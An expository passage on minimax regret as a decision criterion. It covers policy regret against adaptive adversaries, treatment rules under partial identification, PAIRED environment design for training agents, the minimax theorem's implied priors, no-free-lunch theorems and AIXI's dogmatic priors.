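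They describe an algorithm that finds an action to which the adversary always responds by making every option as bad as possible, then repeats that action forever. Its standard regret barely grows because all the alternatives are equally bad. They call this "learning how to make its competitors look bad". The procedure that takes the opaque box half the time in the threshold problem does the same thing.

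Policy regret reveals this algorithm's failure, but it also makes traps a problem again. Suppose the player's most likely first action is y, with probability p. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the player started with y, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The player's current action never affects its current loss, so its standard regret is zero. Its policy regret is about pT, and p is at least 1/2 if there are two actions. This is Heaven or Hell with an adversary that knows which button the player is most likely to press. Arora and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adversary.

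Their second adversary is a diagonal problem for EXP3, a randomised algorithm similar to Hedge but for players that see only the loss of the action they took. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's standard regret is at most about 312. The adversary runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss to the probability that the copy gives it. EXP3 drifts towards equal probabilities and loses about half a point per round. A player that takes the same action in every round loses less and less per round, because the copy moves away from that action.

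The positive result is for adversaries with limited memory, which react only to the player's last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks. The player repeats one action throughout each block, and the learning algorithm receives only the block's average loss. If the blocks are much longer than m, then for most of each block the adversary is reacting only to the action the player is testing. An algorithm whose standard regret grows like √T then has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

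This method would teach an agent to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem where the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in each round, so a learner that compares single rounds drifts towards two-boxing. Over a block of 100 rounds, always one-boxing averages at least $990,000 per round, while always two-boxing averages at most $11,000. The result doesn't cover a predictor with unlimited memory.

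### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Players cannot always keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that this is true of a game whose payoffs depend on the player's last two actions. If those two were the same, repeating the action pays 0.5 and switching pays 1. If they were different, the player gets nothing in this round. With these payoffs, though, a player with two actions can take each of them twice in turn, average 0.5 and have low regret of both kinds.

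If switching pays 0.8 instead of 1, a player can't have both low standard regret and the highest possible average payoff. A player that always repeats the same action earns 0.5 per round, the highest possible average. But it could have earned 0.3 more in every round by secretly switching, so its standard regret grows by 0.3 per round. A player with low standard regret has to switch at least as often as it repeats, and each switch leads to a round that pays nothing, so it averages at most about 0.43.

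Arora and colleagues think such games are unlikely to arise when the other player pursues its own interests and isn't trying to cause regret. They prove that if both players use learning algorithms with low standard regret that change their behaviour only gradually, both players also have low policy regret.

Economists have applied minimax regret to cases where a person responds to the rule out of self-interest. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023), a company division knows which projects are available and proposes some of them, and headquarters approves one or none. Suppose project A is worth 4 to headquarters and 10 to the division, and project B is worth 10 to headquarters and 5 to the division. The division always has A and sometimes also has B, and it can propose only one.

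If headquarters approves everything, the division hides B, and headquarters has a regret of 6. If headquarters never approves A, it has a regret of 4 when A is the only project. But if it approves A with probability 0.49, the division expects 4.9 from proposing A and 5 from proposing B, so it proposes B whenever it can. Headquarters' largest regret is then 2.04, when only A is available.

Guo and Shmaya's general solution has the same form. Headquarters approves any project that is good enough for it, and approves the others with a probability that falls as the division's gain rises. Randomising works here for much the same reason as in Death in Damascus, since the division responds to the probabilities. The benchmark is the best project available, whatever the rule, so headquarters can't reduce its regret by making the alternatives worse. But once the division has proposed A and the toss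 has gone against it, headquarters would do better to approve A anyway, so the rule works only if headquarters can commit to it in advance.

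## What happened where minimax regret was used to choose a policy?

Economists have used minimax regret to choose medical treatments and social programmes, and computer scientists have used it to train agents in simulation. In both fields, people often can't say how likely each case is, so they define a class of possible cases and look for a policy with low regret on all of them.

### From trial data to treatments

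Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considers a planner who must use the results of a randomised trial to choose treatments for a whole population. The planner needs a *treatment rule*, which assigns treatments for every result the trial could produce. If each patient either recovers or doesn't, the class of problems can contain every possible pair of recovery rates for two treatments. The planner still assumes that future patients will respond as the trial's patients did.

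Under maximin, as in the earlier hospital example, the planner never gives up an old treatment with a known cure rate. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, extend this result to an old treatment whose own payoff is uncertain:

1. Take only the cases where the new treatment is no better than the old one. No rule does better in these cases than always using the old treatment.
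2. So no rule can guarantee more than the old treatment's worst payoff in these cases.
3. If the old treatment's worst payoff over the whole class is no lower than this, then always using the old treatment achieves the best possible guarantee. The planner can ignore the data.

If both treatments might be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically ranks all rules equally, including those that ignore the data.

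Minimax regret does use the data, because a rule's regret in a given case is the chance that it picks the worse treatment times the difference between the treatments. Suppose the trial estimates the difference in recovery rates with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the hospital chooses whichever treatment did better. If the true difference is 7.5 points, the hospital picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time, so its regret is 1.7 points, the largest this rule can have. Regret is lower at smaller differences because mistakes do less harm, and at larger differences because mistakes are much rarer.

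Many hospitals and regulators instead keep the old treatment unless the new one passes a significance test. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the largest regret in this example is about 8.4 points, five times as much. It occurs when the new treatment is about 14.5 points better, an improvement the test misses 58% of the time. Manski reports that, in computations with Tetenov for trials of many sizes and designs, choosing the treatment with the higher success rate always came much closer to the best possible result than common tests did.

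This simple rule only approximates minimax regret. In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) calculated the exact minimax-regret rules and found that they differ considerably from the simple rule in small samples and with certain trial designs.

Stoye also found that minimax regret can ignore the data. Suppose a hospital wants a separate recommendation for each age, and the class allows people of different ages to respond in unrelated ways. The minimax-regret rule for 40-year-olds then uses only the trial data from 40-year-olds. As the hospital divides patients into finer groups, each group contains fewer trial patients, and in the limit the rule uses no data. The hospital can avoid this by narrowing the class, for example by assuming that people of similar ages respond similarly.

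### Classes built from what the data cannot rule out

A larger sample doesn't help if the study never collects the kind of information that is missing. Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* if the data and assumptions confine it to a range that even unlimited data of the same kind would not narrow to a single value. Manski proposes using this range as the class, so that the class contains whatever the data and credible assumptions can't rule out.

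Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 30% of patients, of whom 80% recovered, and treatment B to the other 70%, of whom 60% recovered. The doctors chose who got which treatment, so we don't know how each group would have done on the other one. If nobody who got B would have recovered on A, then A's recovery rate for the whole population is 0.3 × 80% = 24%. If all of them would have, it is 94%. The same reasoning gives a range of 42% to 72% for B.

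| Treatment | Lowest recovery rate | Highest recovery rate | Largest regret if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 94% | 72 − 24 = 48 points |
| B | 42% | 72% | 94 − 42 = 52 points |

Maximin gives everyone B, which has the higher minimum. If everyone must get the same treatment, minimax regret picks A, because A's largest regret is 48 points and B's is 52. If the planner can divide the population, minimax regret gives B to 48% of people, which is A's largest regret divided by the sum of the two. The largest regret, averaged over the population, is then about 25 points, because either the 52% on A lose an average of 48 points or the 48% on B lose an average of 52.

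The data add very little here, because a planner who divided the population equally without looking at the data would have a maximum regret of 26 points. Someone who assumed that the doctors had in effect assigned treatments at random would compare 80% with 60% and give everyone A. That recommendation is much firmer, but it depends entirely on the assumption.

Minimax regret also doesn't always divide the population among treatments. Stoye (2007) showed in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* that when three or more treatments are undominated, the rule may give everyone the same one.

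The planner has to add assumptions to reduce the maximum regret. Manski gives an example where three clinicians use the same treatment. The records limit its survival rate to 40–70% for one clinician's patients, 20–60% for another's and 50–100% for the third's. If we assume that the three groups would respond alike, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

If a rival treatment's survival rate is between 30% and 90%, minimax regret gives it to 57% of patients, and the largest regret is 17 points. That limit depends on the three groups responding alike. If they don't, and each clinician has the same number of patients, the first treatment's average survival rate could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and the same division of patients could have a regret of 27 points.

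Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that the best choice can change greatly with the class of possibilities considered, even if the options, the payoffs and the criterion stay the same. If the class is too small, some options look dominated when they aren't, and if it is too large, the planner keeps options that credible information would have eliminated. They would like decision makers to use a "realistic" class, but admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". No class includes possibilities that nobody has thought of.

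### A policy tried in other countries

Montiel Olea and colleagues work through a case where a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. It has an estimate of the policy's effect in each of those countries but not in its own. The class contains every pattern of effects in which two countries' effects differ by at most C for each unit of distance between their characteristics. The researcher chooses both C and how to measure distance.

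In an example based on real data, the nearest country is 7.5 units away and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. With C = 2.5, the effect at home could be up to 18.75 higher or lower than in that country. Maximin never adopts the policy, whatever the estimates are. Dominance doesn't help either, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule is dominated in this example, or in any similar problem where the data can leave open whether the policy helps. By contrast, if the data came from the government's own country, only simple rules that adopt the policy when the estimate is above some cut-off would be undominated.

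Minimax regret has infinitely many solutions here. Two that are easy to describe both give the policy to a share of the population that rises with the nearest country's estimate. In one, the share rises in a straight line from 0% at an estimate of about −18.75 to 100% at about +18.75. In the other, it follows a smooth S-shaped curve that never reaches 0% or 100%.

| Estimate from the nearest country | Share treated, straight line | Share treated, smooth curve |
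|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% |

Both rules reach their largest regret, about 9.4, when the true effect in the nearest country is zero. The effect at home could then be 18.75 or −18.75, and both rules treat half the population on average. A rule that adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive has a largest regret of about 12.5.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also compared the two rules for each possible true effect in the nearest country. Away from zero, the straight-line rule has the smaller worst-case regret almost everywhere, and its advantage grows with the size of the effect. The two rules still tie under minimax regret because their largest regret across all effects is the same. Governments may find it hard to treat some people and not others, so Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the minimax-regret rule that least often treats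 only part of the population, which is the straight-line rule.

The value of C matters more than the choice between these rules. If C is below about 0.65, minimax regret has only one solution, which adopts the policy for everyone or for no one. If the researcher sets C to 2.5 but effects can actually differ by up to 5 per unit of distance, the straight-line rule's largest regret is about 21 instead of 9.4. The best rule when C is 5 would have a largest regret of 18.75.

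### Training an agent on environments chosen for regret

Developers often train learning agents in simulation without knowing what the agents will face later. One common method, *domain randomisation*, draws training environments at random, which amounts to averaging over them with equal weights. Another applies maximin by training a second program to build environments in which the agent scores as badly as possible. This tends to produce environments that no agent can solve.

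Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method based on minimax regret, called PAIRED. It trains three programs together: a designer that builds environments, a learner, and a second agent that helps to estimate the learner's regret. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer builds an environment, such as a maze.
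2. The learner and the second agent each try it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the designer and the second agent to make this number larger, and the learner to make it smaller.

If the maze is impossible, both agents score 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the designer gains nothing. The designer also has a reason not to make mazes harder than necessary. An agent that reaches the goal scores 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit it used. With a limit of 250 steps, the second agent scores 0.91 if it needs 25 steps and 0.55 if it needs 125. The designer therefore does best with the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve, so the mazes have to get harder as the learner improves.

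The number in step 3 can be a poor estimate of regret because it compares the learner with another agent in training instead of the best possible policy. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimate is 0 although the true regret is large. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a point where the learner can't improve on its own and the designer and the second agent can't improve even by changing together. If the designer and the second agent could still improve by changing together, the proof shows only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent in every environment. Two equally bad agents would meet this weaker standard. Training isn't guaranteed to reach either point.

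### When minimax regret finds a policy that succeeds

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every score falls in either a success range or a lower failure range, and that the gap between the ranges is wider than either one.

The policy that always succeeds where possible has regret smaller than the gap in every environment, because its score is always in the same range as the best score. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret there at least as large as the gap. So a minimax regret policy can't fail in a solvable environment.

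Maximin and averaging don't have this property. In the example against maximin, policy A scores 0 in both of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin picks A, which never succeeds, because A's worst score is 0 and B's is −1. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret picks B.

The example against averaging has five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them, which counts as a success. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four environments and fails with a score of 0 in the fifth, which is a different environment for each policy. With equal weights, each of these five averages 80, so averaging ranks them above the policy that always succeeds. Under any other weights, at least one of the five still averages 80 or more, because their mean score is 80 in every environment. Minimax regret selects the policy that always scores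 75, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

The second example holds only if the agent can't randomise. An agent that picks one of the five other policies at random has an expected score of 80 in every environment, so its regret is only 20. Under minimax regret, the agent would then choose this mixture, although it fails one time in five. The theorem doesn't cover such mixtures, since their expected scores can fall between the success and failure ranges. If a score of 100 really is that much better than 75, choosing the mixture is fine. If avoiding failure matters more, the scores should reflect that.

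### How the trained agents did on new tasks

For the main experiments, Dennis and colleagues limited the problems to mazes on a 15-by-15 grid with a wall around the edge. The designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 obstacles on the 169 squares inside. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze at a time. The researchers then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with 50 attempts for each method.

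| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case designer | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

These results date from 2020 and come from very small networks, so the success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The comparison between methods is more useful. All three methods did well on the easy tests, although the agent trained against a worst-case designer did noticeably worse than the others on one of them.

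PAIRED still required some guessing about what the agent would face. Dennis and colleagues chose the training algorithm's settings by testing agents on a small set of validation mazes, including a labyrinth and a maze that differed from those in the final tests. They tuned the rival methods the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the settings still reflected some knowledge of the final tests.

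The results also depended on how the designer built its mazes. In an alternative version, it went through the grid square by square and could place any number of obstacles. The agents then learned to solve only mazes with a path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained designer of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent can learn from these, so the estimated regret stays at 0 and the designer can't learn either.

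In another experiment, the learner controlled a simulated one-legged hopping robot while the designer pushed on its joints. Once the worst-case designer could push at full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and learning stopped. PAIRED kept the task solvable. Dennis and colleagues then changed the robot's mass and friction, which the designer had never been able to vary, and the agent trained with PAIRED performed better. This is evidence that training for low regret can help outside the class, although no theorem guarantees it.

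The experiments also tested two other ways of estimating regret. One compared the best score in a population of agents with the average. The other used two agents and treated the better-performing one as the second agent. On the hard mazes, agents trained with either method did better than those trained on random environments or by the worst-case designer, but worse than those trained with the original method. They probably did worse than the original because the designer could no longer coordinate with one fixed second agent, as the theorem about minimax regret assumes.

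### When learning stalls

PAIRED rewards its designer for finding mazes where the learner's regret is large, even where the learner cannot reduce it. Suppose some mazes end in two identical doors, with the goal behind one of them, and the learner can open only one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these mazes, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose the learner also has a regret of 0.4 in ordinary mazes, which practice would reduce to 0. The designer gets more reward from the mazes with doors, so it stops building ordinary ones, and the learner never gets that practice. The learner's largest regret is 0.5, the lowest possible, so its policy is already a minimax-regret policy even though it does badly in ordinary mazes.

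*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes this problem and shows experimentally that training for minimax regret can stall in this way. It proposes a stricter criterion that minimizes the largest regret and also requires the agent to do well in environments where its regret can still be reduced. An algorithm based on this criterion kept learning after standard minimax regret training had stalled.

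The government choosing between the straight line and the smooth curve has the same difficulty. Its largest regret comes from a case where no rule can do better, so minimax regret doesn't determine how well the rule should do in other cases.

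## Is choosing a problem class just choosing a prior in another form?

The planners and designers who used minimax regret didn't have to say how likely each case was, but they still had to decide which cases to consider. The government in the example of a policy tried abroad had to set C, and the researchers who trained agents in mazes had to fix the size of the grid. Such decisions can change which option the rule selects. So perhaps a planner who picks a class is also picking a *prior*, a probability distribution over problems adopted before seeing any evidence. A theorem that Wald adopted from game theory makes this idea precise.

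### The distribution behind a minimax-regret choice

In the discussion of irrelevant rivals, procedure A scores 0 in problem 1 and 10 in problem 2, while B scores 6 and 5, so A's regrets are 6 and 0 and B's are 0 and 5. An agent that uses A with probability p has an expected regret of 6p in problem 1 and 5(1 − p) in problem 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 5/11, where both are 30/11, or about 2.73. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for this minimum with two options, MN/(M + N), where M and N are the options' largest regrets. Without randomising, the lowest maximum regret an agent can guarantee is the smaller of M and N, here 5.

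Now suppose that Nature, the imaginary opponent in Wald's game, chooses the probabilities of the two problems and tells the agent what they are. If problem 1 has probability w, A's average regret is 6w and B's is 5(1 − w), and the agent picks the procedure with the smaller average regret. That regret is largest when the two are equal, at w = 5/11, where it is again 30/11. The least favourable distribution therefore gives problem 1 a probability of 5/11 and problem 2 a probability of 6/11.

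The two calculations give the same number because of the *minimax theorem*. If there are finitely many problems and the agent may randomise, then the smallest largest regret that any procedure can achieve equals the largest average regret that Nature can force on an agent who knows the distribution. Call this common value v. It follows that the minimax-regret procedure is also the best procedure for the least favourable distribution:

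1. The minimax-regret procedure has a regret of at most v in every problem, so its average regret is at most v under any distribution.
2. Under the least favourable distribution, no procedure has an average regret below v.
3. The minimax-regret procedure therefore has an average regret of exactly v under that distribution, and no other procedure does better.
4. Average regret is the average benchmark minus the average payoff. The benchmark doesn't depend on which procedure the agent picks, so the procedure with the lowest average regret also has the highest average payoff.

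Someone who minimises the largest regret acts as if they believed in the least favourable distribution and maximised expected payoff. The same argument works for maximin. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) points out a related result for dominance, that undominated procedures are almost always best for some distribution.

*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) sets out the theorem's conditions. The theorem fails if the agent can't randomise. In the example, the best unmixed choice is B, with a largest regret of 5, but no distribution forces an average regret above 30/11. The theorem can also fail if there are infinitely many problems. Suppose the agent and Nature each name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and whoever names the smaller one wins 1 from the other. For any procedure the agent uses, some fraction is small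 enough to beat it almost every time, so its worst loss is 1. But if Nature has to announce its distribution first, the agent can name a fraction that beats it almost every time. The two values are 1 and −1 instead of being equal.

Duanmu and colleagues prove that the two values are equal in every decision problem if priors may also assign infinitely small probabilities. Someone who accepts such priors can therefore justify any minimax choice by a prior, or by something close to one.

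### One more problem

The implied distribution depends on the class. Suppose we add a third problem where A's payoff is 10 and B's is 0, so A's regret is 0 and B's is 10.

| Problems in the class | Probability of using A | Largest regret | Implied weights | Best unmixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5/11 | 30/11 (about 2.73) | 5/11, 6/11 | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5/8 | 15/4 (3.75) | 5/8, 0, 3/8 | A |

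B's regret is now larger in problem 3 than in problem 2, so only problems 1 and 3 matter. The agent sets 6p equal to 10(1 − p) and uses A more often than before. If it can't randomise, it switches from B to A, because A's largest regret is still 6 and B's has risen to 10.

Nobody has argued that problem 3 is likely. The agent has accepted only that the problem belongs on the list, yet now acts as if its probability were 3/8. On this view, whoever drew up the list chose a prior without noticing.

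### No free lunch

The study of search provides another argument for the same conclusion. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider algorithms that look for a low value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time, never the same point twice. They prove that, when the sets of points and possible values are finite and all possible functions are weighted equally, all such algorithms perform equally well on average after any given number of checks. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the values found.

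A small example shows why. There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. If an algorithm finds a 1 at the first point, eight functions are still possible, and at each of the other points four of these have a 0 and four have a 1. So it makes no difference which point the algorithm checks next. The same is true after every further check, because the values seen so far give no information about the rest.

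An algorithm that always moves towards lower values therefore does no better, on this average, than one that always moves towards higher values. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives an example from machine learning. Researchers usually keep the method that did best on held-out data, but by the corresponding theorem for learning, keeping the method that did worst is just as good on average.

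Wolpert and Macready used equal weights as a mathematical tool, not because they believed that all functions are equally likely. They concluded from the theorem that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of functions it is run on. Any advantage over random search must come from a departure from equal weights. Wolpert writes that designers usually specify the distribution of functions implicitly, for example by restricting attention to a class of problems.

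In some classes, all algorithms still tie. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, with equal weights inside a class, this happens if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the class always gives a function in the class. The four functions that have a 1 at exactly one of the four points form such a class, and every algorithm needs 2.5 checks on average to find the 1.

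If we remove the function whose 1 is at the fourth point, the class is no longer closed. That removal alone creates a difference between an algorithm that leaves the fourth point until last, which now needs 2 checks on average, and one that starts there, which needs 3.

Closed classes are rare. Of the 65,535 non-empty classes of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points, only 31 are closed. Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply values change between neighbouring points, break the closure. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) studies restricted classes on a search space small enough for a computer to list all 2²⁴ functions, and finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others.

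When the class isn't closed, some algorithm will do better than others, but the designer has to know which. Wolpert and Macready stress that the mere existence of structure is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. All algorithms tie again if we average over all possible distributions of functions instead of over all functions.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives more weight to functions that a shorter program can compute, and under that weighting algorithms no longer all perform equally well on average. Wolpert objects that arguments based on program length assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms suit it.

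### Equal averages, unequal regrets

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns averages, and two algorithms with the same average can have different largest regrets. Wolpert and Macready give an example with three points, each with a value of 1, 2 or 3. Each algorithm checks two points and scores 2 if it finds a 2 and a 3, 0 if it finds a 1 and a 2, and 1 otherwise.

- The first algorithm starts at point 1. It goes on to point 2 if it sees a 1 or a 2, and to point 3 if it sees a 3.
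- The second algorithm starts at point 2. It goes on to point 1 if it sees a 1, and to point 3 if it sees a 2. Suppose that it also goes to point 1 if it sees a 3.

Both algorithms average 1 over all 27 functions. They tie on 18, the first is ahead by one point on five, and the second is ahead by one point on three and by two points on one. The largest regret is therefore 2 for the first algorithm and 1 for the second, so minimax regret selects the second, while someone who weights all the functions equally is indifferent. Even on the class of all functions, then, using minimax regret is not equivalent to using a uniform prior.

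We don't know how much such differences matter in practice. Wolpert and Macready had only a few examples and could not say how common they are. Wolpert later speculated that the differences might help justify comparing methods on held-out data.

Under worst-case scoring, one algorithm can do better than another even on average over all games. In Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, an algorithm plays practice games and then chooses a move, which is scored by the opponent's most damaging reply. Suppose the algorithm has tried every reply to one move and never scored less than 4. If another move scores 3 against the first reply tried, its worst result must be below 4, so the algorithm can stop testing it. An algorithm that skips such tests has a higher average, and it needs no information about which games are likely, because it can identify useless tests from the scoring rule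 and the results so far.

### Why the implied weights are not beliefs

The minimax theorem proves that a suitable distribution exists, but not that the distribution matches anyone's beliefs. Adding problem 3 to the class reduced the implied weight of problem 2 from 6/11 to 0, but learning that a third problem is possible is no reason to conclude that the second is impossible.

The weights also depend on which procedures are available. Adding the rival C from the earlier example, which scores −10 in problem 1 and 20 in problem 2, changes the implied weights of the two original problems from 5/11 and 6/11 to 15/31 and 16/31. The agent then mixes B and C and never uses A. C's availability is no evidence about which problem the agent faces, so it should not change the agent's beliefs about that. Lim and Park make the same point about statistical rules in general. A Bayesian's prior comes first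 and applies to every decision, whereas the least favourable distribution depends on the criterion and the available rules, and may not be unique.

They give an example of how implausible such a distribution can be. A government has studies of a policy from two other populations. The effect at home can differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first population and by up to 1 from the effect in the second, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second study and adopts the policy if that study's estimate is zero or more. Suppose the estimates are 5 and −0.05. The rule rejects the policy, even though the effect at home would be at least 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04 if we took the lower end of the first study's 95% confidence interval and subtracted the largest allowed difference.

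To agree with the rule, a Bayesian would have to believe that the effect at home is either about 1.13 or about −1.13. Even in the better case, the true effect in the first population could be at most 3.13, so the estimate of 5 would be almost two standard errors too high. The distribution contains these two values because they make the government's decision hard, not because anyone has evidence for them. Similarly, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves that when a planner tests a policy in stages, the least favourable distribution can't put all its weight on the policy having no effect, because then no decision would be a mistake.

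The implied weights don't determine the choice. With weights of 5/11 and 6/11, A and B both average 60/11, so every mixture of them does too. Maximin uses A with probability 1/11, which guarantees an expected payoff of 60/11 in both problems, while minimax regret uses A with probability 5/11. Both mixtures are optimal for a Bayesian who believes in those weights, but that Bayesian could also use A every time and have a regret of 6 in problem 1.

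The mixture of 5/11 stands out because its expected regret is 30/11 in both problems. Its average regret is therefore 30/11 under every distribution over the class, so two people with opposite beliefs about the problems can both rely on this guarantee.

### What a class leaves open

A class also requires less information than a prior. Defining a class takes only a yes or no for each problem, while putting a prior on a class of twenty problems takes nineteen numbers as well.

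Using equal weights still means supplying those numbers. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from thinking all of them equally likely. In their example, a delivery robot has broken either one cupcake or ten, and small changes in the weights change its best option. With equal weights, the robot should check the box, but that option wins by only 1 point on a scale of thousands. If the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 51%, the robot should go back, and if it is 49%, the robot should continue. Minimax regret also picks checking, but doesn't depend on such small differences in probability.

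As we saw with column duplication, listing a problem twice leaves minimax regret unchanged. In the example with A and B, Nature can split the weight of 5/11 between two copies of problem 1 in any way without changing the mixture.

So a class is only part of a prior. It determines which problems can have any weight, and the payoffs determine how much weight each one gets. The drawback is that minimax regret must either count a problem fully or leave it out. A Bayesian who thinks problem 3 far-fetched can instead give it a probability of one in a million, so that it hardly affects the choice.

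### Between a class and a prior

Several rules let a person say a little more than a class does and a little less than a prior. One is *gamma-minimax*, the statisticians' name for rules like Hayashi's, which judge a procedure by its worst average over a set of distributions. (Statisticians write the set as the Greek letter gamma.)

In the choice between A and B, one rough judgment is enough to keep a far-fetched problem from determining the answer. Suppose the agent can say only that problem 3 has a probability of at most 10%. If it uses A with probability p close to 5/11, the worst distribution gives problem 3 the full 10% and puts the other 90% on whichever remaining problem has the larger regret. The agent does best at p = 5/11, the same mixture it would choose without problem 3, and its average regret is then at most 3. This mixture stays best while the cap is below 37.5%. If the agent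 doesn't randomise, it prefers B while the cap is below 20%.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) applies the same idea to medical and social policy. The planner has a prior for the quantity that the data can reveal but only a range for the effect that matters. To find the best rule, the paper uses the imaginary game against Nature, proposing a least favourable distribution and working out the best reply to it. The planner's actual beliefs are represented by the set of priors, and the least favourable distribution is a tool of proof.

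Halpern and Leung take another approach, giving each distribution in a set a weight from 0 to 1. They object to plain sets because each distribution is either fully in or fully out, and one might object to problem classes for the same reason. If the robot allows that each cupcake had a 0.001 or a 0.01 chance of breaking, why is it sure that the chance was not something else? The weights make the boundary of the set less sharp.

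If problems 1 and 2 have a weight of 1 and problem 3 has a weight of 0.1, B's regret of 10 in problem 3 counts as 1. That is less than its regret of 5 in problem 2, so problem 3 has no influence. Problem 3 affects the mixture only when its weight is above 0.5, and the unmixed choice only when its weight is above 0.6.

These weights are not probabilities, because they need not add up to 1. An agent can give a weight of 1 to every hypothesis in an infinite list, whereas no probability distribution can treat all of them equally. Before the robot hears anything about the cupcakes, all its weights are 1 and its rule is minimax regret. Evidence then moves the rule towards maximising expected payoff.

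The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a simpler compromise in 1951. The agent scores each procedure by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, where the weight on the best payoff represents the agent's optimism. With a weight of 60%, A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and B scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, so the agent picks A. No single prior produces both scores, because the agent evaluates A as if problem 2 had a probability of 60%, and B as if problem 1 did.

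Hurwicz's rule requires only one number, but it is still sensitive to far-fetched problems. Adding problem 3 lowers B's worst payoff to 0 and its score to 3.6, however unlikely the problem is.

### Who justifies the class?

Anyone who uses these rules still has to defend their choice of class or set. This can be hard, as in the debate over "fair" decision problems, where each definition of fairness suited a particular theory.

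Worst-case reasoning can't settle which problems belong in the class. Suppose a planner isn't sure whether to include problem 3 and applies minimax regret to that question too, looking for the procedure with the smallest maximum regret over both versions of the class. The larger class contains every problem in the smaller one, so the answer is the same as for the larger class alone. Each further doubt adds more problems, until the class contains everything that hasn't been ruled out. On a class that large, as the hidden codes showed, every procedure has a regret close to the maximum. Averaging over all distributions doesn't help either, because the search algorithms tie again. Someone has to rule problems out for reasons that come from outside the criterion.

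Bayesians have a similar regress with their priors. The most ambitious attempt to end it is the *universal prior* that AIXI uses, which gives more probability to environments that shorter programs can describe. But a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *universal machine* that runs it, a computer that can run any program.

This choice matters little for pure prediction. When the universal prior predicts a computable sequence, a change of machine changes the limit on the number of errors by only a constant. It matters a great deal for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer can run, such as "always press left", and construct a machine whose universal prior makes AIXI follow it:

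1. The new prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. Ordinary possibilities share the remaining weight, which is about 1%.
2. An agent with this prior expects less than 0.01 from any departure, on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.
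3. Experience never corrects the prior. While the agent follows the policy, the environment with the punishment and the ordinary possibilities predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay the same.

Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a limited lifetime, using a new machine that scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so that all policies have the same expected reward.

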